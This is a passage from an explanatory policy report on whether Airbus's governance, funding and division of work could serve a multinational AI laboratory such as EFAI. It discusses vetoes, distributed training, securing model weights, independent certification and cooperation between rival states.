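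The brief is more definite about how the company should operate than about who would control it. It says that managers should base commercial decisions on customers' needs and that no country should have a permanent quota. The division of work would change as the members' abilities changed, so a country that was good at testing models could take over that job from another. The brief leaves the legal form open. The company could be a merger on the Airbus pattern, a cooperative like the early Visa, a federation in which the firms keep much of their autonomy or, most likely, something designed for the purpose. The choice matters because a federation could leave each firm with the kind of veto that slowed the Airbus consortium.

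Tan and colleagues want to start small, with four laboratories in one passage of their paper and two in another. They estimate that ten people could build a first product in three months, using 100,000 *GPU-hours* at a cost of about $150,000. A GPU-hour is one hour of use of a GPU, the type of chip that most developers use to train AI. The company would first build demand for existing open models, which anyone can download, and leave a $2 billion frontier model for later. A cheap trial would test whether the laboratories can work together, but it would show much less about whether governments would keep cooperating once the project cost billions.

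The brief also calls for clear milestones and an orderly shutdown if the company fails. A shutdown plan addresses Seabright's warning that politicians cannot bring themselves to close failed projects only if the members agree in advance on when it would apply. Otherwise, each government would have a national laboratory to defend, as the Airbus governments had factories to defend.

The brief's main account of Airbus is one page long. It credits public finance and national specialisation with much of the company's success, and mentions the failure of the A380 in passing. It omits the leadership crisis of 2006 and 2007, although the crisis is directly relevant to its demand that the consortium act "with the speed and coherence of a single lab". The brief also praises a division of work that hardly changed for decades, which is in some tension with its rejection of permanent quotas.

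### Four conditions for another Airbus

European politicians have called for an "Airbus of" chips, cloud computing, batteries and satellites as well as AI. Nouveau (2026), in *Airbus of… Lessons for European Industrial Collaboration*, asks when such a venture is likely to succeed. The paper, for the Brussels think tank CERRE, compares Airbus with three other projects: Unidata in computers, Gaia-X in cloud and data infrastructure, and the satellite navigation system Galileo. It identifies four conditions that make cooperation easier:

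- Governments and firms have no attractive alternative, either at home or with partners outside Europe.
- The partners contribute different abilities and do not compete for the same technologies, contracts or customers.
- Governments can create early demand by buying the product themselves.
- Each partner believes that it receives a fair share of the financial, industrial and technological benefits.

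Unidata's failure fits the second condition well, because all its members made computers. Gaia-X had trouble with the first and third, because European businesses could already buy cloud services from American companies, and governments have little influence over what businesses buy. Tan and colleagues cite Gaia-X as a politically driven project that made little commercial sense.

Galileo had an easier start because governments wanted their own navigation system and could pay for it from public budgets. But Tan and colleagues report that budget problems and disagreements among member states repeatedly delayed it. Public demand can therefore sustain a project without preventing delays. There are too few cases to tell how much each condition matters, so the four conditions are more useful for checking a proposal than for predicting whether it will succeed.

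Nouveau's fourth condition is compatible with the ban on permanent quotas in *Airbus for AI* if countries accept benefits other than a share of the work. Every country in a joint AI company could use the whole finished model, whereas only one city could have the A380 assembly line. Governments might still insist on jobs and data centres, which are easier to show to voters.

Nouveau also warns that strategic autonomy and commercial competitiveness do not automatically support each other. A government may choose a domestic supplier to stay independent even when a foreign product is better, and that supplier then has less reason to catch up.

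### The case for pooling computers, researchers and data

Charles Martinet of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative led the drafting of *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a November 2025 memo with 29 signatories, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The memo mainly warns about dependence on foreign suppliers. A country that relies on American or Chinese models risks losing access to them or exposing its data, but without them it may fall behind economically and militarily. The memo calls the mid-sized economies in this position "bridge powers" and argues that only a partnership would give them competitive models under their own control at a cost they could bear.

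The economic argument rests on a difference between two kinds of cost. Running a model costs more as more people use it, so each country can pay for its own use. Training costs the same however many countries use the result. If ten countries each train a similar model, they pay for it ten times, and if they train one together, they pay once. The saving grows as training becomes more expensive. The memo projected the following costs for the leading developers:

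| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Largest cluster of computers | $3.0 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

Pooling existing computers would not provide enough capacity. The memo put American capacity in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. China had the equivalent of 231,000, and the other six G7 members had 79,000 combined, about 7 percent of the American figure. The plan therefore depends on new installations, above all the European Union's five planned "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips. The partnership could rent computers at first, but the memo recommends relying as little as possible on machines that are foreign-owned or located outside the member countries.

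The partners would bet on promising lines of research and on reliability rather than try to match American spending. The memo considers reliability an unmet need in industries that cannot risk errors. To show that a lab can compete with a smaller budget, it cites Mistral and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, whose models came fairly close to the leading ones. However, these examples show what a focused company can do with a small budget, and a group of governments would first have to create such a company.

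The memo is also hopeful about recruiting researchers, whom it proposes to attract with high salaries, enough computing power and a public mission. Of the 100 most cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. But this count includes people such as a French researcher who has spent twenty years in California, so it is weak evidence of how many would move back.

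Shared data would bring a smaller advantage. Developers can find most training data on the public internet, but they have to pay experts to label and correct the rest, and partners could divide that expense.

A government might reasonably ask why it should pay for any of this when it can download an open model for free. At the time, some open models trailed the best closed ones by only about three months in certain abilities. According to the memo, licences can restrict what users do with open models (Meta's Llama licence ruled out most military uses), and governments may stop companies from publishing models that could help attackers. These are good reasons not to depend on free models forever, but for now they are the kind of attractive alternative that, on Nouveau's account, makes partners less willing to commit.

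### The CERN alternative

Many planners would rather copy CERN, which does research and sells no product. The European Commission's scientific advisers proposed a "CERN for AI in Science" in March 2024, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a European large-scale initiative on artificial intelligence*, and the Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025) describes the partnership behind the gigafactories as "akin to a CERN for AI". The most detailed reasons come from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank with its own CERN proposal. Its *Frontier AI initiative* argues that a non-profit laboratory can attempt risky research that commercial laboratories have less incentive to do, and can work without the pressure to release a new model every few months. CERN has 24 member countries and researchers of more than 100 nationalities, and the think tank sees such mixed teams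 as a way to move money and computers to the best projects regardless of where they come from. Its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* connects the proposal to Europe's shortage of trustworthy AI of its own. Tan and colleagues object that research consortia have the wrong incentives for making a product and too little access to capital. Both sides may be right, because the think tank wants a laboratory that does research and Tan and colleagues want one that makes products.

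### EFAI, a laboratory of seven countries

The governments chose a non-profit. France, Germany and the European Commission had first announced a "European Frontier AI Initiative", which seems to have been the forerunner of EFAI and was to begin in the first quarter of 2026. In February, the initiative's planners had still not settled its funding, location or leadership, according to *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026). They were considering research on AI agents, on robots and other physical systems, and on "world models", which predict how an environment will change.

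Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched EFAI in December with the Commission's support. All seven belong to the European Union, although the Centre for Future Generations had suggested including Canadian, Swiss and British partners.

The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes a laboratory for research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power for universities. It is meant to work "beyond large language models", practise open science and give rise to new companies. Unlike Airbus, EFAI therefore has no product of its own to sell. Start-ups would have to turn its results into products, and it is not yet clear who would own the rights to them.

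Private partners have committed €800 million over five years. They include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, and the American chipmaker AMD. Tan and colleagues cited AMD's purchase of Silo AI as a warning, yet the company is helping to pay for a project meant to strengthen European sovereignty. Its funding need not give it any control, but it makes the rights attached to private money important.

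The governments plan to contribute 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years on public computers, equivalent to running about 11,400 GPUs continuously.

| Computing capacity | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| EFAI's planned share of public computers | about 11,400 |
| Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany | 24,000 |
| One planned EU gigafactory | more than 100,000 |

The comparison is approximate because the chips differ in speed, and the value of the hours is just as uncertain. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, the price implied by the trial budget in *Airbus for AI*, 500 million hours would be worth $750 million. The governments' contribution in computing time would then be of the same order as the private partners'.

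This budget is large for a research institute but small for a frontier developer. The private commitment averages €160 million a year, while the Oxford-led memo forecast that the largest training run of 2027, the year EFAI is due to start work, would cost $2.8 billion. EFAI could not compete by training the same kind of model on the same scale. Its best chance is to find a method the large companies have neglected, which fits its stated purpose but is much harder to plan than building an aircraft.

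### Who would control EFAI

The founders intend to use a *European digital infrastructure consortium* (EDIC), a legal form through which EU member states can jointly build and run digital infrastructure across borders (*Italy, France, Germany and Netherlands launch EU consortium*, 2025). An EDIC has its own governing bodies and legal personality, so it can sign contracts in its own name. The Commission has to approve each one and, according to the Élysée, has promised to speed up the process for EFAI.

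The members of an EDIC are states, whereas the members of the Airbus consortium were national firms. This could simplify decisions, because a minister would not have to act through a national company, but it also brings governments closer to the daily running of the laboratory.

The existing Digital Commons EDIC, which is based in Paris and supports open-source software and other shared digital tools, gives some idea of how this might work. According to NGI Commons' *Digital Commons EDIC takes shape with more countries, director and first projects* (2026), its founders were France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, and its observers include Finland and Poland, so all seven EFAI countries already take part. The founding states sit in its general assembly, which approved the director unanimously. The rules may not have required unanimity, however, and EFAI may adopt different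 rules.

It is still unclear how EFAI's members will vote, where the laboratory will be and who will run it. EFAI has an advisory committee, which can improve decisions but can't settle disputes between governments. Its members include Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

Before the launch, the Centre for Future Generations recommended a director with both scientific standing and political skill, and a board that mixed technical experts with political representatives. It also advised the founders to move away from decisions by consensus, citing the poor experience of earlier European ventures. It named the UK AI Safety Institute, which Matt Clifford helped to found, as a model for a quick start. However, that institute answered to one government, so its founders did not need seven governments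 to agree.

The choice of site will be an early test. The countries may split the laboratory among several cities to satisfy everyone, as Airbus split work on the A380 between Toulouse and Hamburg. Researchers can work together at a distance more easily than workers can join fuselage sections, but a split could still leave separate teams, each with its own methods and protected by its own government.

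### A board of ministers for Mistral and SAP

France and Germany have planned much more direct political control for a narrower project. In BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025), the German digital ministry and the French government announced a partnership with Mistral and SAP, Germany's largest software company. The firms would build AI tools for public administrations, for example to sort invoices, run audit checks, draft documents and help citizens check whether they qualify for benefits.

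A Franco-German EDIC board, chaired by the responsible ministers of both countries, would direct the work and coordinate the two companies' contributions. EADS also had two chairmen, but they came from its industrial shareholders rather than from governments. The announcement contains no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the ministers. It left the details of governance and finance to a binding agreement that the governments and companies planned to sign by mid-2026.

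The project nevertheless meets several of Nouveau's conditions. Mistral makes AI models and SAP makes business software, so they contribute different things. Each country has a national firm in the partnership, and the two governments would be the first customers, using the tools in their administrations between 2026 and 2030. EFAI has no such customer for its results.

Being the customer is also risky, as the A400M showed. Ministers who chair the board would be buying from firms they want to succeed, and might accept late or disappointing software to protect them. The partners kept the plan open to other European suppliers, which could be a safeguard, but only if the ministers are prepared to replace a French or German firm with a better one from elsewhere in Europe.

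## Which Airbus arrangements would work in a joint AI laboratory

No group of countries has yet built a frontier AI model together, so judging which Airbus arrangements would carry over requires both technical research and inference. This section starts with the division of work, because governments lent money and defended their vetoes largely to secure a share of that work.

### Dividing the work

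Airbus could divide the work of building an aircraft because the parts meet at only a few joints. Staff in Broughton can work on a wing for months without consulting colleagues in Hamburg, as long as both keep to the agreed dimensions. Training a large model is different because all the computers adjust the same weights. At each step they process a *batch* of text, calculate how to change the weights to predict that text better, and make the change. In the usual method, no computer can start the next step until all of them have the new weights, and a very large run may have more than a million steps.

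The computers don't have to be in one place, though. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, the research group Epoch AI worked out how to spread one enormous training run over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would hold a full copy of the model's weights, process part of every batch of data and combine its results with those of the other sites. The model would read 2,000 trillion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, in batches of 1.1 billion, so the sites would combine their results about 1.8 million times. To finish in 100 days, each batch could take about 4.8 seconds. If combining the results added a quarter of a second per batch, the run would take about 5 percent longer, or five more days.

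A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 kilometres of fibre between the sites, and with fast enough links the whole exchange would take about 220 milliseconds. The links would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres. Nvidia has tested the method on a smaller scale, training a model with 340 billion *parameters* (the numbers that make up the weights) across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

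So the objection that a large model must be trained in one place is too strong, but distance still creates difficulties. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), it is unclear how far apart the sites can be for the largest runs. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus if they can get enough power for one, because long links add points of failure and every site needs its own permits.

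The work would also be divided differently than at Airbus, because all 23 sites would run the same software on the same model and none would specialise. A host country would get construction work, some permanent jobs and physical control of the machines, but not the rare skill that made Britain's wing builders hard to replace. The sites would have to agree on their tools even more closely than Hamburg and Toulouse needed to, and mismatched design software at those two sites left A380 cables too short. EFAI has no technical need for more than one site, because its planned computing time would fit within a single existing supercomputer. Epoch AI's imagined run would use about 3.7 million GPUs, more than 300 times EFAI's planned capacity.

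Other tasks are easier to share. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* recommends a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states, so that enough leading researchers work side by side. Members could run the finished model at their own sites and *fine-tune* it there (train it further for a particular use). The memo also cites a French and British project in which each country uses its own computers to contribute to a shared model without handing over its data. These examples and the experience of Airbus suggest the following division.

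| Task | Could countries divide it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and labelling data | Yes, by language or subject | Partners need common standards |
| Pre-training | Yes, across linked sites | One team has to control the software and the schedule |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, each country for its own uses | National versions may drift apart |
| Evaluation | Yes, and separate teams may find more faults | A country may be lenient towards its own researchers' work |
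| Deployment | Yes, each country can run its own copy | Every copy is another target for thieves |
| Siting of computers | Yes, when the partners plan the sites | The host country can switch them off |

Most of these tasks need people and software more than specialised factories, so a laboratory could move them between countries more cheaply than Airbus could move a fuselage plant. The ban on permanent quotas in *Airbus for AI* is therefore more realistic than it would have been for aircraft. Data centres are the exception, because once a country has built one, its government will want the laboratory to keep using it.

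### Launch loans for a short-lived product

A launch loan suits a product that sells for decades. Frontier models go out of date much faster, so a laboratory would have to repay the loan from a few years of sales. Tan and colleagues suggest that a public AI utility might recover its investment over two or three years. The largest training run forecast for 2027 would cost $2.8 billion. To repay that over the same period, the laboratory would have to earn between $0.9 billion and $1.4 billion a year from the model on top of its running costs, before any interest. If a competitor released a better model after six months, the government could lose most of its loan.

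Launch loans might work better if governments lent money for computers. A data centre can train several generations of models, and a lender can take it over if the borrower fails. Airbus's loans were unsecured, so they did not give lenders this protection. EFAI could not use a launch loan in either form, because it will have nothing to sell.

### What a veto would cost

Airbus partners could tolerate long disputes because aircraft changed slowly. An AI laboratory would have much less time to settle them, because AI models improve quickly. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the time horizon on mostly software tasks doubles about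 every 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon of the leading models grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) over a delay of *m* months, or roughly tenfold over a year.

| Length of delay | A dispute at Airbus or EADS that lasted about as long | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Choosing the second pair of chief executives, 2004–2005 | 1.7 | 3 times |
| 12 months | None, for illustration | 3.3 | 10 times |
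| 19 months | Leaving the technical director's post empty, 1974–1976 | 5.3 | 39 times |
| 24 months | Freezing payments between the consortium and its members, 1974–1976 | 6.7 | 102 times |

A tenfold longer time horizon does not make a model ten times as useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports slower progress on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A laboratory that, like EFAI, wanted to discover new methods might therefore fall behind more slowly than the table implies.

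The measurements are also uncertain, although the trend is more reliable than any single figure. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for one model, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A 10 percent change either way would put one year's growth between 8 and 13 times. The choice of period matters more, and nobody knows how long the recent pace will last. Cotra notes that the time horizon doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and at that rate it would grow slightly less than fourfold during a year's delay.

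A dispute would rarely stop the whole laboratory either. Airbus kept building aircraft while its partners withheld money from one another. Similarly, AI researchers could run smaller experiments while ministers argued about a site, and could partly catch up later by studying newer open models. The calculation applies most directly to a veto on buying computers or starting a training run.

It would make sense for a joint laboratory to keep vetoes over decisions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, and to remove them from budgets, appointments and the choice of software. A partner that blocks the release of a dangerous model helps the others too. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a draft plan for jointly building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than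 people), argues that being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about vetoes from nuclear controls, research ethics boards and export controls. It argues that vetoes work when they are binding and apply at a specific decision point, so that they restrict uranium enrichment, for example, but not uranium chemistry.

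Forethought bases its voting rules on Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and the other founders 15 percent between them. The rest would be available to later members and other cooperating countries. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, including deployment and the release of weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With the nine founders that Forethought suggests, any four could block a major decision, but only the United States could do so alone. The Airbus consortium, by contrast, gave a full veto to CASA, which held 4.2 percent.

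France and Germany would be very unlikely to accept the American share of the votes in a European laboratory, but they could adopt the distinction between ordinary and major decisions. They could also borrow from the current Airbus board, where a few directors can delay a decision by staying away but cannot block it. In the laboratory, a veto could expire after a month unless a second country supported it. At the recent pace, growth over that month would be about a fifth.

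The case for paired leadership is weaker. The two directors of a fast-moving laboratory would have to agree on every large experiment, and replacing them would mean negotiating two appointments at once. Defenders of parity can reply that EADS would not have existed without it, and a government may refuse to pay for a laboratory that another country runs. Equal votes on the board would meet much of that concern, and the partners could alternate the nationality of a single director. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* also favours oversight by member states, with appointed leaders free to run operations.

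### Leaving with the weights

When Britain left the Airbus project in 1969, it could not take the A300 with it. Its wing factory needed the other partners' fuselage, and the partners needed its wings, so both sides had reasons to keep trading. A country that left a joint AI laboratory with a copy of the weights would have the whole product. The remaining partners would still have their own copy, but they could no longer decide who used the model or for what. A partner that can leave with a copy of the weights also has more power to make demands while it stays.

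The copy would soon lose much of its commercial value. To improve it, the departing country would need computers, researchers and knowledge of how the laboratory trained it. According to the Oxford-led memo, leading developers rely mainly on trade secrets rather than patents, so losing a few senior researchers could do more damage than losing one set of weights. This reply is strong for ordinary commercial models but weaker for a model that can help an attacker, because such a model can remain dangerous long after better ones exist.

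EFAI plans to practise open science, so it might avoid the problem by publishing its results. A member could then take only what outsiders already had. But a country could stop paying and still use the results, so the governments would need other reasons to stay, such as influence over the research programme or access to the computers.

For a laboratory that keeps its weights secret, researchers have looked for ways to prevent anyone from training or running the model unless all the partners agree. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls this *shared model governance*. The simplest method is to split the model and give each partner different parameters. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018) proposed this because it adds little computation. But a partner with most of the parameters might be able to retrain the rest for much less than a new model would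 cost.

*Secure multi-party computation* offers better protection by splitting every number among the partners. If one parameter is 7, three partners could hold 12, −9 and 4, which add up to 7 but don't individually reveal it. To double the parameter, each partner doubles its own share, giving 24, −18 and 8, which add up to 14. Multiplying two secret numbers is harder because the partners have to exchange messages, and a large model performs billions of multiplications for every word it produces. *Homomorphic encryption* allows calculations on encrypted numbers but is also slow. The 2018 paper ruled out both methods for training large networks, and the 2024 survey still listed them as open problems.

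There has been limited progress since then. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a way for partners to train and run a model without any of them ever holding all its weights. It cites a public run in which separate participants trained different layers of a model with 7.5 billion parameters. The model that Nvidia trained across two data centres was 45 times larger, but one company controlled both sites and had no partner to hide the weights from.

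Forethought suggests encrypting the weights and giving each founder part of the key, "if technically feasible", so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. This would protect stored weights well. But ordinary computers have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls those computers may then be able to copy the weights.

A contract could supplement the technology by offering a departing government money, or a licence to keep using the model, in exchange for deleting its copy. BAE Systems similarly left Airbus by making EADS buy its shares at an independent valuation. But nobody can prove that no copy of a model remains. It would be safer for partners to use the model through a shared service from the start, with only a few sites holding the weights, although some governments would feel dependent on the hosts.

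### Security rights over weights and computers

The French and German security agreements protect named defence assets, and most of their terms have a fairly clear counterpart in AI. The laboratory could place the model weights and the main computing sites in a separate company. Governments could require the right to approve some of its directors and to veto any transfer of the weights to outsiders, as well as first refusal if the company sold a data centre.

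Computing sites are easier to protect than model weights. A data centre, much like a missile factory, is large, fixed and subject to the laws of the country it stands in. Weights can be stolen without a buyer or a contract. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes. A business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second could send a full copy abroad in less than an hour, whereas governments would usually have months to examine the sale of a missile business. A legal veto over weights would help only if technical controls prevented people from copying them, for example by limiting how much data can leave a site and requiring staff from two countries to approve any export.

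A second difference is that all the members of a joint laboratory would have a claim to the same secret, the model's weights. France's rights cover missiles that French industry builds for the French armed forces, and Germany does not need access to them. If every member of the laboratory had France's rights, each could stop the others from licensing the model, and licensing would again require unanimity. The agreement would therefore have to list the actions that need consent, such as military use or access for a new country, and leave ordinary use to the managers.

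A reader of Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) commented that a multinational AI project would find it hard, if not impossible, to keep its technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. Forethought accepts that more participants could make security harder. But Airbus's French and German partners kept the nuclear missile business inside a shared company for years, with separate rights and separate management. That worked because most employees and partners never needed to see the secrets. Researchers in a joint AI laboratory might need regular access to the weights, so its managers would have to restrict far more of the daily work.

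### Who would certify the model

France, Germany and Spain used their rights in Airbus to protect jobs, defence assets and national influence, rather than to make aircraft safe. Aviation authorities were responsible for safety, and they have to certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. Their engineers can demand test results and refuse approval. An authority outside the partnership, such as the American one, also has no factories in Hamburg or Toulouse to protect. Planners who copied only the Airbus ownership structure for an AI laboratory would leave out the regulators, who did most to make Airbus aircraft trustworthy.

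No equivalent authority yet certifies frontier models. A guide from METR lists the main rules for their developers as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the European Union's Code of Practice. The Californian law, for example, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they do not need a licence before releasing a model.

Outside experts do examine some companies, usually by agreement. Anthropic gave METR confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up its research for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR had still seen the evidence and could tell readers where redactions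 affected its conclusions. An aviation authority also keeps trade secrets from the public. It differs from METR mainly in its powers, because METR could not have compelled Anthropic to cooperate or stopped it from releasing a model.

The owners of a joint laboratory might be tempted to certify its models themselves. In EFAI's case, the European Commission both supports the project and enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose models. A government that has spent hundreds of millions of euros on a model and promised voters that it will reduce dependence on America has a reason to overlook the model's faults. It would be safer to give the power to stop a release to an authority with its own budget and staff. Tan and colleagues suggest funding independent audits with a small charge on the utility's revenue.

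One advantage of joint ownership is that partners can watch one another. A French evaluator would have no reason to hide a German team's mistake, and seven governments would find it harder to conceal a dangerous project than one company would. But partners look hardest for faults that affect their own interests, and rivalry between sites on the A380 may have given managers a reason to hide bad news. AI testing is also less mature than aircraft testing, so even an independent authority would sometimes have to decide without a reliable test.

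### Allies and adversaries

Every arrangement considered so far assumes that the partners are allies, as France and Germany are. But the most ambitious proposals for joint AI development would include countries that regard each other as military threats.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) made an early proposal of this kind in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They suggest that powerful states such as the United States and China could champion it. Member countries would ban all training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations outside MAGIC. Its scientists would work in separate groups at a highly secure site, perhaps in Singapore, and would stop building more capable models if they could not show that the current ones were safe. By Epoch AI's figures, xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 500 times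 as many operations as this limit, so governments would now have to halt an industry that was still small in 2023.

Unlike Airbus, whose governments could tolerate competition from Boeing, MAGIC needs a monopoly and would fail if one large country trained a powerful model in secret. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that including more countries could weaken security, so they propose that many countries join the ban but few take part in the most advanced research. They leave political feasibility aside, so their paper is more useful as a description of a goal than as evidence that rivals would accept it.

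The history of nuclear weapons gives reasons to doubt that the United States and China could run a laboratory together. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The plan failed, and one study cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) concludes that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to secure American dominance. China could see a laboratory built on American models and chips in the same way. Hatz also describes research on nuclear safety cooperation, which found that sharing complex technology requires a lot of trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information. The partners in a joint laboratory would have to share such technology every day.

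Rivals have nevertheless accepted close inspection when both gained from it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the first START treaty let American and Soviet inspectors keep a permanent watch on certain missile sites. For years the two sides settled their disputes in the treaty's joint commission, which decided by consensus. The later New START treaty dropped the permanent watch and relied more on periodic inspections and exchanges of data. Russia stopped allowing inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation the following year, citing Western support for Ukraine. So adversaries can cooperate on a dangerous technology, but a conflict elsewhere can end the arrangement. Aircraft partners face a milder version of this risk, and the FCAS fighter partnership broke up even though its members were allies.

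The treaties limited and counted weapons that each side had built for itself, which is much less demanding than building them together. Some recent proposals also distinguish limiting a technology from developing it jointly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that depends on the United States and China, would restrict development and use inspections to check compliance. Its executive council would act by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. A veto would do less damage here than in a joint laboratory because a deadlock would usually leave the existing limits in place, though it could stop them from keeping up with the technology. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control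 agreement that also works by consensus.

This newer work mostly proposes joint development among allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) pairs an inspection agency and a non-proliferation treaty with a separate American-led partnership of allies to develop AI. Forethought leaves China out of its founding group because it expects the United States to refuse China's inclusion, though China could join later. It concedes that excluding China could lead to racing or conflict. An allied laboratory might therefore be easier to run but worsen the wider rivalry with China. Airbus, whose main competitor was an American company, never posed this problem for its governments.

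Forethought also suggests that American allies could use the Airbus model as leverage. Threatening to build their own "Airbus for AGI" would strengthen their position when they asked the United States for a share of control. Britain, France and Germany might gain some influence even if their laboratory never caught up, but only if Washington believed they could agree on how to run it.
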